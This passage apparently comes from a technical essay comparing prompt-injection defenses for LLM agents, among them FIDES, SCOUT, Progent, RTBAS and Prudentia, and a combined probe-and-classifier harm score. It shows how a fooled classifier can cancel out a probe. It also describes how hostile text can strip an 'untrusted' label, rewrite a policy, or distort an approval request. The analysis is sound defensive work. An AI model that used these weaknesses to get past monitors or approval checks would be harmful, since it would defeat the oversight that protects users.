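In FIDES, code checks every call against the rules after the planning model has chosen it, so the rules decide whether the call goes ahead. In SCOUT, the fixed rules are only one of several votes, and the small language model can exclude them. In Anthropic's combined score, either the probe or the classifier can outweigh the other. If the probe gives *z* = 2, a probability of 0.88 that the exchange is harmful, and a fooled classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.25 and the probability falls to 0.44. Combining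 scores this way is reasonable for two detectors that offer no guarantee on their own, but it would be a poor way to handle a rule that does offer a guarantee.

As with the refund score, a language model can weaken a rule by supplying its input. Progent's policy becomes easier to influence if a model rewrites it after reading a tool result. Kolluri and colleagues describe RTBAS, which uses attention patterns and a language-model judge to decide which labels carry over to new data. If hostile text causes the judge to drop an "untrusted" label, the code will correctly apply its rule to a false label.

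In Prudentia, the planning model can request an endorsement but can't grant one, and code decides when an action needs approval. The person asked for approval can waive the rule, in which case the guarantee depends on that person's attention. Kolluri and colleagues warn that people who receive frequent requests start to approve them without reading, and that attackers may try to manipulate what the request shows. They suggest building the request from the labels and the recorded origin of the data. An attacker can't alter the labels, but an explanation written by a model that has read the attacker's email might repeat the attacker's claims.
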